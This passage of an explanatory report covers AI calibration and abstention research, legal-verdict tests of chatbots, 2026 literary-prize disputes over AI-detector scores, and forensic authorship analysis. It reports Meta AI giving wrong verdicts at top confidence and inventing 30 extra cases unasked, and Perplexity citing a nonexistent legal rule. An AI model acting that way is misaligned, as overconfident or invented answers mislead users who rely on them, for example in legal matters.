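(1/*N*) × Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²,

where *N* is the number of verdicts, *pᵢ* is the stated confidence in verdict *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The expected calibration error sorts the verdicts into groups with similar stated confidence and calculates

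Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|,

where *n*ₖ is the number of verdicts in group *k*, *a*ₖ the share of them that are right, and *c*ₖ their average stated confidence.

Suppose three chatbots each give ten verdicts and get six right, but state different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.24 | 0 |
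| 100% for two, both right; 50% for eight, four of them right | 0.20 | 0 |

For the chatbot in the top row, the Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33, and the calibration error is the gap between 90% confidence and 60% accuracy. The other two chatbots are perfectly calibrated, so each has a calibration error of zero. The one in the bottom row is more useful, and has a lower Brier score, because it picks out two verdicts that a user can rely on.

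In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) used a simpler measure for legal verdicts: the share of all cases in which a system was wrong but rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10. They wrote 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law. Most used the facts of established court cases, with names, dates and places removed to make the cases harder to recognise. The last ten concerned a 2018 amendment that gave judges less discretion over whether to order someone to carry out a contract. In early 2026 the researchers gave the scenarios to ChatGPT (GPT-5.2), the free version of the search engine Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They told each system to act as the equivalent of a justice of India's Supreme Court, give a definitive verdict, cite its legal authority and provide a confidence score.

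| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts out of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong verdicts | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

All 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts came with a confidence of 9 or 10, so a lawyer who double-checked only the verdicts with lower scores would have caught none of them. ChatGPT was even more confident on average, but it was also more accurate. The percentages combine how often a system is wrong with how confident it is when wrong, since a system that makes more mistakes has more chances to make confident ones. As a share of wrong verdicts, the confident ones made up 57% for ChatGPT, 64% for Perplexity and 100% for Meta AI, though ChatGPT had only seven wrong verdicts, four of them confident.

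Perplexity gave a wrong answer that looked convincing on one of the amendment cases. After a seller broke a contract, the buyer hired someone else to complete the transaction without warning the seller. The law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity cited a "7-day cure period" that does not exist. The systems got only seven, six and five of the ten amendment cases right. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training text outweighed the new rule, but say their test could not confirm this.

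The study is small, and the prompt probably raised the confidence scores, as John and colleagues acknowledge. In one scenario the law was unsettled because the Supreme Court had withdrawn its 2022 ruling on the point. The researchers wanted a system to flag the uncertainty, yet their prompt required a definitive verdict. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. After the last scenario, it invented 30 more and gave each a verdict, an authority and a high confidence score. It seems to have treated the confidence score as just another field to complete. John and colleagues do not present their figures as a measure of calibration, and readers can infer little from them about how the same systems would do on other legal questions or with a prompt that allowed "unclear".

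### Uncertainty that does not reach the reply

To abstain well, a system needs an internal signal that separates the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong. There is fair evidence that models often have one. John and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that language models "mostly know what they know" on standard question sets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It found internal signs of whether a problem was solvable, but the models often still failed to answer that an unsolvable problem had no solution.

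A confidence signal can also affect how often a model abstains without making it abstain at the right rate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on multiple-choice questions with four options. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the instructions set the confidence threshold for answering at 10%. The best of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the instruction with coherent probabilities would never have abstained.

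*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention so far, evaluated 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with unknown answers, missing information, false premises or outdated facts. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. A possible reason follows from the argument about scoring. Reasoning training often rewards a model for reaching a correct final answer, so if every practice problem has one, the model is never rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved.

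Work from 2026 shows that the problem persists at least in smaller models, though newer models may do better. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, ten open models committed to an answer on 13% to 43% of unanswerable questions. *PhantomBench* found that a model's behaviour when asked about invented concepts predicts its behaviour with rare real ones well. Someone who wants a chatbot's opinion on an obscure legal doctrine can therefore test the chatbot first by asking about a doctrine that does not exist.

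Verdicts on particular cases are harder to test in this way, because testers have to know which questions are unanswerable. They can make a mathematics problem unanswerable by leaving out a number, but nobody can be certain that a given essay contains no evidence of who wrote it. Testers can still check whether the essays a system declines to judge are the ones it would have got wrong.

### What it costs to abstain

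Rewarding abstention during training changes how models behave. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models partial credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) states the reward for abstaining in the prompt, so that one model can learn to be bolder or more cautious as the situation requires. Such training can be fragile. When Moon tried something similar, a small model trained on two thresholds did not consistently follow others, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt.

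A model that abstains too often withholds useful answers. When Moon's models had to answer every question, they were right on 35% to 61% of them. A model that would get 500 of 1,000 questions right but abstains on 910 can give at most 90 right answers, so it withholds at least 410. If ChatGPT had refused every contract-law question, it would have avoided 7 wrong verdicts but withheld 53 right ones. That may leave a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer worse off, while a judge who can look up the law loses much less.

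Anthropic's recent models show the trade-off in practice. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, but only 15th on the part that measures how well a model avoids wrong answers by declining. The system card for the 5.1 models reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on this test and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. (Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026.)

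The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a mistake loses 1 point, which is the right penalty for a user who needs to be 50% sure of an answer. If a new model gives five more right answers and five more wrong ones per 100 questions, its net score stays the same. But for a user who needs to be 75% sure, each mistake should take off 3 points, which makes the new model 10 points worse. No single rate of abstention suits everyone, so a developer who sets one for all users has to choose which users to prioritize.

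Stated confidence could get around this, because users could apply their own thresholds. But somebody would first have to check how often answers given with 90% confidence are right on the kind of case in question. Moon tested a version of this by asking each model how likely its answer was to be right, correcting the estimates using questions with known answers, and applying the threshold outside the model. At a threshold of 0.5, this beat the "I abstain" line when the correction came from the same set of questions. When the correction came from one trivia set and the questions from another, it did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75. A correction that can fail between two sets of trivia may also fail when carried over from trivia to contract law or to naming the author of a text.

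Besides giving a verdict or refusing, a chatbot can also hedge, leave out doubtful details or ask questions, as Kalai and colleagues note. Asked for Kalai's birthday, a model could have truthfully answered "sometime in autumn" if it knew that much. A chatbot that cannot tell who wrote an essay can suggest that the teacher look at earlier drafts or ask the student to explain an argument from it. This gives the teacher a way to find out, though someone still has to do the checking, whether that is the teacher, the school or the chatbot's maker.

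## Judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, teachers began asking chatbots who had written an essay. In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' assignments into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and withheld grades when it said yes. Chatbots have no access to what they wrote for other users, so ChatGPT could only judge from the text itself, which the models of the time did badly. Some students offered time-stamped versions of their documents as evidence that they had done the work.

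OpenAI had tried a different approach in January 2023, when it released a classifier trained to tell AI-written text from human text. By OpenAI's own figures, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written, it would correctly flag 26 essays and wrongly flag 81, so about three out of four flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

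Other detectors made most of their mistakes on one group of writers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven of them. As HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from a British think tank on higher education, recounts, the detectors classed more than 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English as AI-generated. Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the perplexity is

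(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*),

so a text in which every word had a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, which makes low perplexity a sign of a chatbot. But people writing in a second language may also stick to common words and phrases, and the detectors confused the two.

Some students accused in this way complained and won. In July 2025, the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct. According to HEPI, three of the four involved international or second-language students, and the reviewers found at least partly against the university in three.

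OpenAI still warns people not to do what the Texas instructor did. Its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* said in November 2026 that ChatGPT may make up an answer when asked whether an AI wrote a text, and that such answers are "not reliable evidence of authorship". This was good advice in 2023, but by November 2026 the best models were about as accurate as the best trained detectors, at least when asked carefully.

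### Separating the ideas from the prose

The evidence for this comes mainly from *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an evaluation published in September 2026 by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, which found Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra competitive with commercial detectors at recognising AI-written prose. The paper's own study, from November, also covers who came up with the ideas. A student might write an essay from a chatbot's plan, or have a chatbot write one from the student's plan. Desai and colleagues define ideas as what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and their order, and prose as the words used to say it. There are four combinations, since a person or an AI can supply either.

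The researchers pooled 37,575 documents from 24 public datasets of student essays, peer reviews, news, fiction, academic writing and web text. Most of the datasets pair human texts with fully AI-written ones. In some, a model had rewritten or polished a person's text, and in one, people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas. The main results cover the 36,427 documents left after the researchers removed those with ambiguous labels and those that a model had refused to judge.

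Each model received one document and one prompt, with no web search and no other texts for comparison. The model had to judge the ideas and the prose separately, list the features it noticed, quote a passage for each, rate how strongly each feature pointed to a human or an AI, and weigh the features against each other. Finally, it estimated the AI's share of the ideas and of the prose from 0 to 1. A share of 0.5 or more counted as a verdict of "AI".

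Ten models judged the full collection, and 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026 judged a sample of 860 documents. The 72 included Claude Fable 5.2, which was too expensive to run on the full collection. The table compares Fable's accuracy on the sample with that of two trained detectors: Pangram 4.1, a commercial product that judges prose, and IdeaLens, a research tool that judges ideas.

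| | Prose: Fable 5.2 | Prose: Pangram 4.1 | Ideas: Fable 5.2 | Ideas: IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, human prose | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI ideas, human prose | 100% | 96% | 98% | 68% |
| AI ideas, AI prose | 96.5% | 96.5% | 89.2% | 83.8% |
| Human ideas, AI prose | 81.2% | not scored | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Average | 94.4% | 97.5% (three rows) | 96.6% | 86.3% |

On the three rows where Fable and Pangram both have a prose score, Fable averages 98.8%, slightly more than Pangram. Three other leading models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, had similar results on the full collection, scoring 94% to 95% on prose and 89% to 90% on ideas.

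False positives matter most to someone facing an accusation. Desai and colleagues counted them on 9,687 English documents that they were confident people had written. On prose, Pangram flagged none of these and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one, a rate of about 0.01%, while each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. If a school used a method as accurate as Gemini 4 Carbon was in this test, and 1% of its essays were AI-written, about one flag in a hundred would be wrong, compared with 85 in a hundred for a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. This assumes that the false positive rate would be the same for the school's essays, and one error is too few to estimate that rate precisely.

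Progress has been fast. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got both labels right on 27% of the sample, compared with about 25% for random guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and the best current models reach about 91%. Downloadable models are further behind, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 63%. The general models are also cheaper than Pangram. At standard prices, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram costs $376.

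These explanations are more useful than ChatGPT's rationales for the humanities grants because each observation comes with a quotation that a reader can check. Different models mostly cited the same evidence, such as hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas, but they agreed less on which piece of evidence had decided the verdict. Asking for an explanation also made some verdicts more accurate.

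A reason that sounds sensible can still mislead. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as proof that it predated chatbots. When it used this argument on texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from about 80% to 35%. Desai and colleagues then changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. The leading models changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than when they were simply rerun. So the dates probably didn't decide most of those verdicts, even when the explanations mentioned them.

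One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram Labs, which makes Pangram, and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The main finding, that cheaper general models do the same job as Pangram, does little to promote the product. Still, Pangram Labs has an interest in how its detector performs, and one part of the study uses Pangram's verdicts in place of known answers.

### Edited text, recent news and imitation

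The weakest prose results in the table are for human ideas in AI prose, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI-written. The benchmarks put a text in this group if a person wrote it and a model then edited it, however lightly. In the lightest version of one dataset, the edits changed only 2% of the words in a typical document. Calling such a text human counts as an error in the benchmarks, but many teachers would call it human too. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on this group. As with DEI, the category needs a definition first, and a school that allows grammar tools but forbids rewriting has to decide for itself how much editing counts as rewriting.

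Testers can no longer assume that a person wrote a recent text, so Desai and colleagues used Pangram's verdicts as the answer key for 1,000 news articles published after the release of every model in the test. Leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged about four of the 812 articles that Pangram rated human, or 0.5%, which is about 50 times its rate on the older texts. Other models flagged up to 5%. Some of these flags may be correct, since newsrooms use AI too and Pangram may have missed it. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that a model and Pangram share. The researchers also tested models on 200 stories published or generated after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the answers.

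The false positive count covers only English documents of reliable origin. Desai and colleagues excluded all texts in other languages because they suspected that some were machine translations. That was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it means that the one mistake in 9,687 is not evidence of how often false positives occur in other languages, for example with a French novel.

Someone trying to avoid detection can also tell a language model to imitate a particular author. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three trained detectors on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and scientific writing, and one of them, Pangram, flagged none. The detectors also caught nearly all AI text from simple prompts. But when the researchers asked for imitations, up to one in five AI texts got through, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*,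 and scientific writing was the hardest to catch. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an AI wrote a text than a low score is that a person did.

The instructor in Texas had asked something more specific, which was whether ChatGPT in particular had written the essays. Desai and colleagues tested this too, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of the rest. It attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. GPT-6.1 Sol, from ChatGPT's own maker, got only 59% right even for the three big companies. A model can therefore be very good at recognising AI text and still be a poor witness about whether it wrote the text itself. (The same paper reports that models can often name the human author of a text, which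 is a separate task with different risks.)

### The prize disputes of 2026

In May 2026 the British literary magazine *Granta* published "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, the Caribbean regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. According to *AI is writing prize winning fiction*, by the AI-detection company Pangram, the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted on X that the story seemed AI-generated, and another user ran it through Pangram's detector, which labeled it 100% AI. Other detectors disagreed. QuillBot's put the likelihood at zero, according to *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, an *Independent* report reprinted by Newswav. The *Independent* also tried Pangram, which again labeled the story AI-generated and flagged a group of three smells, "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa", as a common AI pattern. Human writers often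 use groups of three too, so this detail adds little evidence beyond the score.

*Granta* asked Claude about the story. According to a statement by the magazine's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), Claude concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude also named some passages that did not fit the pattern, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, and suggested that any human core lay in those passages and that AI had elaborated around it. Rausing wrote that perhaps nobody would ever know whether the judges had rewarded AI plagiarism, and that the critique might itself reflect AI bias.

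Many people mocked the magazine for this. Desai and colleagues argue that it "was not naive, but just a few months early", and their results support asking a good model. But they tested known models with a fixed prompt, while the statement gives neither the version of Claude nor the exact wording of the question, so nobody can look up an error rate for the answer. The answer is also hard to prove wrong, because "not unaided" would be true whether a chatbot had written the whole story or polished three sentences.

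The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' word. It called its judging "robust" and said that all five regional winners had personally stated that they used no AI (Lovelace, *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*). Such assurances are weak evidence, since a writer who had used AI would probably say the same. The Foundation then carried out a review. By June 30 it was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI, and the story won the overall prize (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). *Granta* stopped publishing the winners.

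The Goncourt Academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, reached the opposite result in September. A pseudonymous account on X had posted Pangram results that rated a bestselling first novel by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, as 100% AI-generated. Orélien denied it and said the first draft dated from 2019, according to *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026) by Entangled Text, which sells writing software. The academy removed the novel from its longlist on September 25 to protect the integrity of a prize for literature written by humans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. Orélien called the campaign racially motivated and promised a file of evidence. RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight books on the next list then went through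 Pangram. In November the winner, Philippe Jaenada, admitted to having used AI in the winning novel to "play with" the reader, according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). The academy apparently accepts some uses of AI, which is another reason to define the prohibited uses before checking for them.

One public dispute over an AI detector's score concerns the Caine Prize for African Writing. Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the prize in October with "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vauhini Vara suggested in *The Atlantic* that the story was AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that the detector, Pangram, had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI.

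Vara had evidence beyond a single score. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that Vara pointed to many metaphors and to repeated sentences of the form "not X but Y", both common in AI prose. Pangram also rated a 2021 story by Kundizeza as fully human, and Vara thought the two stories read as if different people had written them. Kundizeza replied that writers can change their style and improve a good deal in five years. *The Atlantic* mainly argued from a comparison with earlier winners. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners of the prize 100% human, so it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right this time.

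This is a better argument than the score alone because it tests the detector on the relevant kind of writing. If Pangram mistook African literary fiction for AI prose in general, it should have flagged some of the other winners. But 25 stories are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. A detector that wrongly flags one such story in twenty would still label all 25 as human about 28% of the time. Most of the earlier winners also predate ChatGPT and are well-known published fiction, so Pangram may have trained on them as examples of human writing. That would make them easier to classify correctly than a new story.

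Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board of trustees, objected mainly to the procedure. *The Atlantic* had contacted Wakatama on a Friday and published on the Sunday, before anyone had looked at drafts. Wakatama objected to treating AI as the "final arbiter", but not to using it to check entries. That objection is fair, but Wakatama's claim that Pangram was "not yet tested" is wrong. Besides the tests by Epoch AI and by Desai and colleagues, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, had compared several detectors. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% and still detect AI text well.

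The prize's own inquiry took a month. allAfrica's *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026) reports that investigators interviewed the author, the judges and the publishers, and that independent experts analysed the drafts' metadata. The investigators compared drafts and timestamps and, according to NPR, established that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours. The board found no evidence of generative AI and confirmed the award in November.

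### What a score and a draft history can establish

A detector's score can support the claim that a model probably produced the wording of a finished text, but it cannot show who had the ideas or whether the author broke a rule. A draft history can show how the text developed, such as a character first appearing in the third version or a paragraph that the writer reworked over several evenings. These two kinds of evidence do not always conflict, since someone who sketched a plot for weeks and then had a chatbot write it up could have both extensive notes and a high score.

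When pieces of evidence conflict, the weight of each depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. If a detector flags 97% of AI-written stories and 0.1% of human ones, a flag is 970 times as probable for an AI-written story as for a human one. If 1% of the stories that a prize receives are AI-written, the odds that a story is AI-written are 1 to 99 before the test, and a flag raises them to 970 to 99, a probability of about 91%. But if the detector wrongly flags 2% of human stories of the kind the prize receives, the ratio is only 48.5 and the probability is about 33%.

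Draft histories have a likelihood ratio too. Suppose 80% of honest authors could produce a convincing history, and 10% of authors who had used AI could fake one. A convincing history is then eight times as probable from an honest author. If it is independent of the score, it lowers the 91% to about 55% and the 33% to about 6%. All these figures are invented, but they show that neither kind of evidence automatically outweighs the other. Researchers have at least measured detectors' error rates on large collections of text. To measure the error rate of draft reviews, they would need to give investigators genuine and faked histories without telling them which is which, and count their mistakes.

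Some draft histories are much harder to fake than others. Hours of work prove little by themselves, since retyping or editing a chatbot's text also takes time. Timestamps on a writer's own computer can be wrong or altered, so copies that a publisher or friend received by email on a known date are better evidence. The content of the versions matters more than their number. A securely dated 2019 draft from Orélien with the same sentences as the published novel would nearly settle the case, because no language model of 2019 could write a publishable French novel. If the draft shared only the plot, it would show where the ideas came from, but a chatbot could still have written the prose.

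A missing draft history is weak evidence of AI use. Many writers overwrite their files or write by hand, and nobody told earlier generations of students that they would need to prove how they wrote an essay. An institution that wants to rely on drafts should tell people before they start writing that they need to keep them.

The Caine Prize has since changed its rules. According to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), publishers must make a declaration about AI for every story, and AI-generated text is ineligible even after a person has edited it. Spelling and grammar tools are allowed. The prize also needs the writer's consent before it runs a story through a detector. The rules make it clearer what a detector would have to identify, although a story that a person has thoroughly rewritten from AI text is probably among the hardest to recognise.

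### Bias in the detector and bias in the checking

The writers at the centre of the Commonwealth, Goncourt and Caine disputes are all people of colour, and Wakatama told NPR that the pattern is racism. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026) calls AI detectors unreliable and biased against speakers of "non-standard" English. Detectors may wrongly flag some groups more often, or people may choose to check some groups more often. Each claim needs its own evidence.

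The 2023 Stanford result on detectors is out of date, at least for the best tools. The BBC describes a recent study from the Free University of Brussels that found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged English writing by non-native speakers, though it still recommends treating a flag only as a reason to investigate. NPR also reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives of this kind. One reason may be that Pangram does not use perplexity. Its developers look for human texts that are difficult for the detector to classify and train it on those. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) looked at Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three families of detectors. The non-native writers' texts did not have lower perplexity than those of native speakers either. The old bias may well survive in cheaper or older tools, and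 students rarely get to choose which detector their university uses.

None of this directly answers the question about African or Caribbean fiction. Many Zimbabwean and Trinidadian writers have used English since childhood, so they differ from the language learners who were tested. The best available evidence on them comes from past prizewinners. Besides the 25 Caine stories, Pangram's makers ran all the winning Commonwealth stories since 2012 through the detector. According to the newsletter writer Ian Leslie, it rated all of them human except one from 2025 and three from 2026. The prize has about five winners a year, from regions that include Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, so roughly 65 stories up to 2024 passed without a flag. This counts against a strong bias, though the company chose and ran the test. A proper test would use unpublished stories by writers from these regions, written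 under observation or before 2022, and compare the error rates with those for similar British and American stories.

Bias in whose work gets checked can do harm even if the detector treats everyone alike. Suppose it wrongly flags one human story in a thousand, whoever wrote it. If suspicious readers check 5,000 stories by Black writers and 500 by white writers, they should expect five false accusations against Black writers and an average of 0.5 against white writers. They would also catch more real AI use among the Black writers because they checked more of their stories, and the resulting list of scandals would seem to justify the suspicion. Accusation counts cannot reveal this bias without a count of whose work people checked. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) recounts a case from late October, when *El País* reported that Pangram had rated a prizewinning novel by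 the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas 99% AI-generated. A prize can avoid selective checking by giving every shortlisted entry the same test before it announces a winner, with the writers' consent and a chance to show their drafts in private.

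## Naming the person who wrote a text

People want to know who wrote an anonymous threat or an unsigned review. Forensic linguists, who study language as legal evidence, have worked on this problem for more than half a century. By November 2026, a chatbot could also correctly identify the writers of many unsigned texts from the writing alone.

*The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* (Grant, 2022) begins the field's history with a disputed confession. Britain hanged Timothy Evans in 1950 after a court convicted him of murdering his baby daughter. Three years later, another resident of the same house, John Christie, turned out to be a serial killer. The linguist Jan Svartvik studied Evans's statements for a public inquiry and found that the incriminating passages contained significantly more of two clause types associated with police language. Evans received a pardon in 1966.

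Svartvik had no large collection of ordinary English to compare the statements with. By the 1990s Malcolm Coulthard had one, and he checked the disputed confession of another hanged man, Derek Bentley, against 1.5 million words of speech. Most people said "then I", but police statements tended to use "I then", as did Bentley's confession. This suggested that some of the wording was a police officer's.

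### From writing habits to a likelihood ratio

Identifying a text's author rests on two assumptions, which Mikros (2025) sets out in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*. The first is that each person has a distinctive way of using language, called an idiolect. The second is that its features recur consistently enough across texts for a linguist to compare them. A single feature is rarely distinctive. The manifesto of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, shared twelve expressions with his other writings, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably". Many people use each of these expressions, but very few use all twelve.

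To compare texts, a linguist needs writings that the suspect is known to have produced, texts by other people who could plausibly have written the disputed one, and features to measure. The features can be spelling mistakes, punctuation or ways of opening a letter. Stylometry, the statistical branch of the field, often uses very common words such as "the" and "of", because writers seldom control them deliberately. A well-known measure, Burrows' Delta, first expresses the frequency *f* of each word as

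*z* = (*f* − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *μ* is the word's average frequency in the comparison texts and *σ* is its standard deviation. For *n* words, the distance between the questioned text Q and the known writings K is

Delta = (1/*n*) × Σ|*zᵢ*(Q) − *zᵢ*(K)|.

A small Delta means that the styles are similar. But as Grant points out, there is no principled threshold at which two texts are similar enough to conclude that they have the same author. A Delta of 0.9 means little until someone has measured how often two texts by the same person are about that far apart, and how often two texts by different people are. The likelihood ratio is the first frequency divided by the second.

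Suppose an anonymous letter about a company's accounts came from one of 20 employees, and nothing else points to any of them. The odds that Ana wrote it are then 1 to 19. The letter contains the misspelling "alot". So do 60% of Ana's emails of similar length, but only 3% of emails by other people. The misspelling is therefore 0.60/0.03 = 20 times as probable if Ana wrote the letter, and

new odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds = 20 × 1/19 = 20/19,

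which is a probability of about 51%.

This result depends on who the "other people" are. If 15% of emails by Ana's colleagues contain "alot", the ratio is only 4 and the probability about 17%. A second habit could raise the probability again, but the linguist can multiply the two ratios only if the habits are independent. People who write "alot" may also be more likely to write "infact", in which case the second misspelling adds less evidence than it would on its own. The linguist supplies only the ratio, and the prior odds depend on other evidence, such as who had seen the accounts.

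### One suspect, a list of suspects or no list

Naming an author, called authorship attribution, is easiest with a short list of candidates. But the answer is only relative, because somebody on the list always fits best, even if none of them wrote the text. Grant therefore recommends a conditional opinion, for example that the evidence is strongest for Ana among these candidates. The police or the company has to show that the list is complete. If an outside accountant had also seen the figures, the employee who matches best could be innocent.

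Without a list of candidates, the number of possible authors is very large. Researchers have built search tools that rank the users of a forum by how similar their posts are to an anonymous one. In one experiment that Grant describes, with 114,000 users, the top thirty results included another post by the anonymous post's author 48% of the time. With 588,000 users, this fell to 19%. Such a search can give investigators leads, but most of the people it lists did not write the post.

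Authorship verification means deciding whether one specific person wrote a text. The alternative author could be anyone else, so it isn't enough for the suspect to fit better than a few rivals. Grant considers the task hardest when the linguist has only one text known to be by the suspect, because a single text may not be typical of how that person writes.

In the Unabomber case, FBI agents drew up more than 600 comparisons between the manifesto and letters that Kaczynski's family had provided. These helped them get a warrant to search his cabin, where they found bomb-making materials. A linguist for the defence later argued that shared word choices were not enough to justify the search. The court disagreed, so prosecutors could use the materials at trial. The comparisons only had to justify looking for better evidence, which requires much less proof than convicting someone.

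### The field's argument about validation

Forensic linguistics has also had a technique that people used confidently before it was tested. In 1991 Andrew Morton published a method called CUSUM ("cumulative sum"). The analyst plotted two measurements sentence by sentence, typically sentence length and the number of two- and three-letter words. Where the two lines diverged, the analyst inferred that a second author had inserted something. Defence lawyers used such charts successfully in several cases, and in July 1991 one helped persuade the Court of Appeal in London that a conviction was wrongful. By 1994, five published studies had found serious faults in the technique. When researchers replaced visual inspection of the charts with statistical tests, they found no significant effect.

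The damage spread to better methods in 1998, when official guidance for British prosecutors called all linguistic evidence of authorship unreliable. Prosecutors narrowed the guidance to CUSUM in 2005, while preparing a terrorism case, after Grant and a colleague pointed out that the original wording would undermine the prosecution's own evidence.

Nobody can go back and watch an anonymous text being written, but Grant argues that a linguist can show that a method works on texts by known authors, provided those texts resemble the disputed one. They often don't. Common methods struggle with texts under 500 words, while the criminal texts that Germany's federal police examined between 2002 and 2005 averaged 248. Comparing different kinds of writing, such as a suicide note and a diary, is even harder because people change their style to suit the occasion.

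Linguists also disagree about how to choose features. Some look for whatever stands out in each new case, while others choose a set of measurements and test it beforehand. The first group may notice an odd habit that no standard list includes, but testing the features they used last time provides little evidence about the ones they pick next. Grant proposes validating protocols for approaching case questions, rather than systems or general approaches.

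It is probably better to validate the whole procedure than the stylometric program alone, since a procedure can also cover what the analyst knows about the case. In 2004 the police telephoned Grant about Dhiren Barot, a terrorism suspect. They said they had arrested a high-value terrorist and would have to release him in forty hours unless someone could prove that he had written a certain document. Grant now believes that choices made that day compromised the analysis before it began. A test of the whole procedure could reveal whether an analyst under such pressure tends to find what the police need, which no test of the program would show.

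Mikros also wants known error rates, measured for different populations and languages. In one study he cites, the same people wrote about the same topics in English and Greek, and the software identified them significantly more often from their English. Chatbots create a further problem because a text may now contain little of its author's own wording. Desai and colleagues found a sign of this in recently published peer reviews, which are experts' reports on scientific papers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the reviews that the detector Pangram classed as human-written, but for only 3.5% of those Pangram classed as AI-written.

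### What a chatbot can infer from one text

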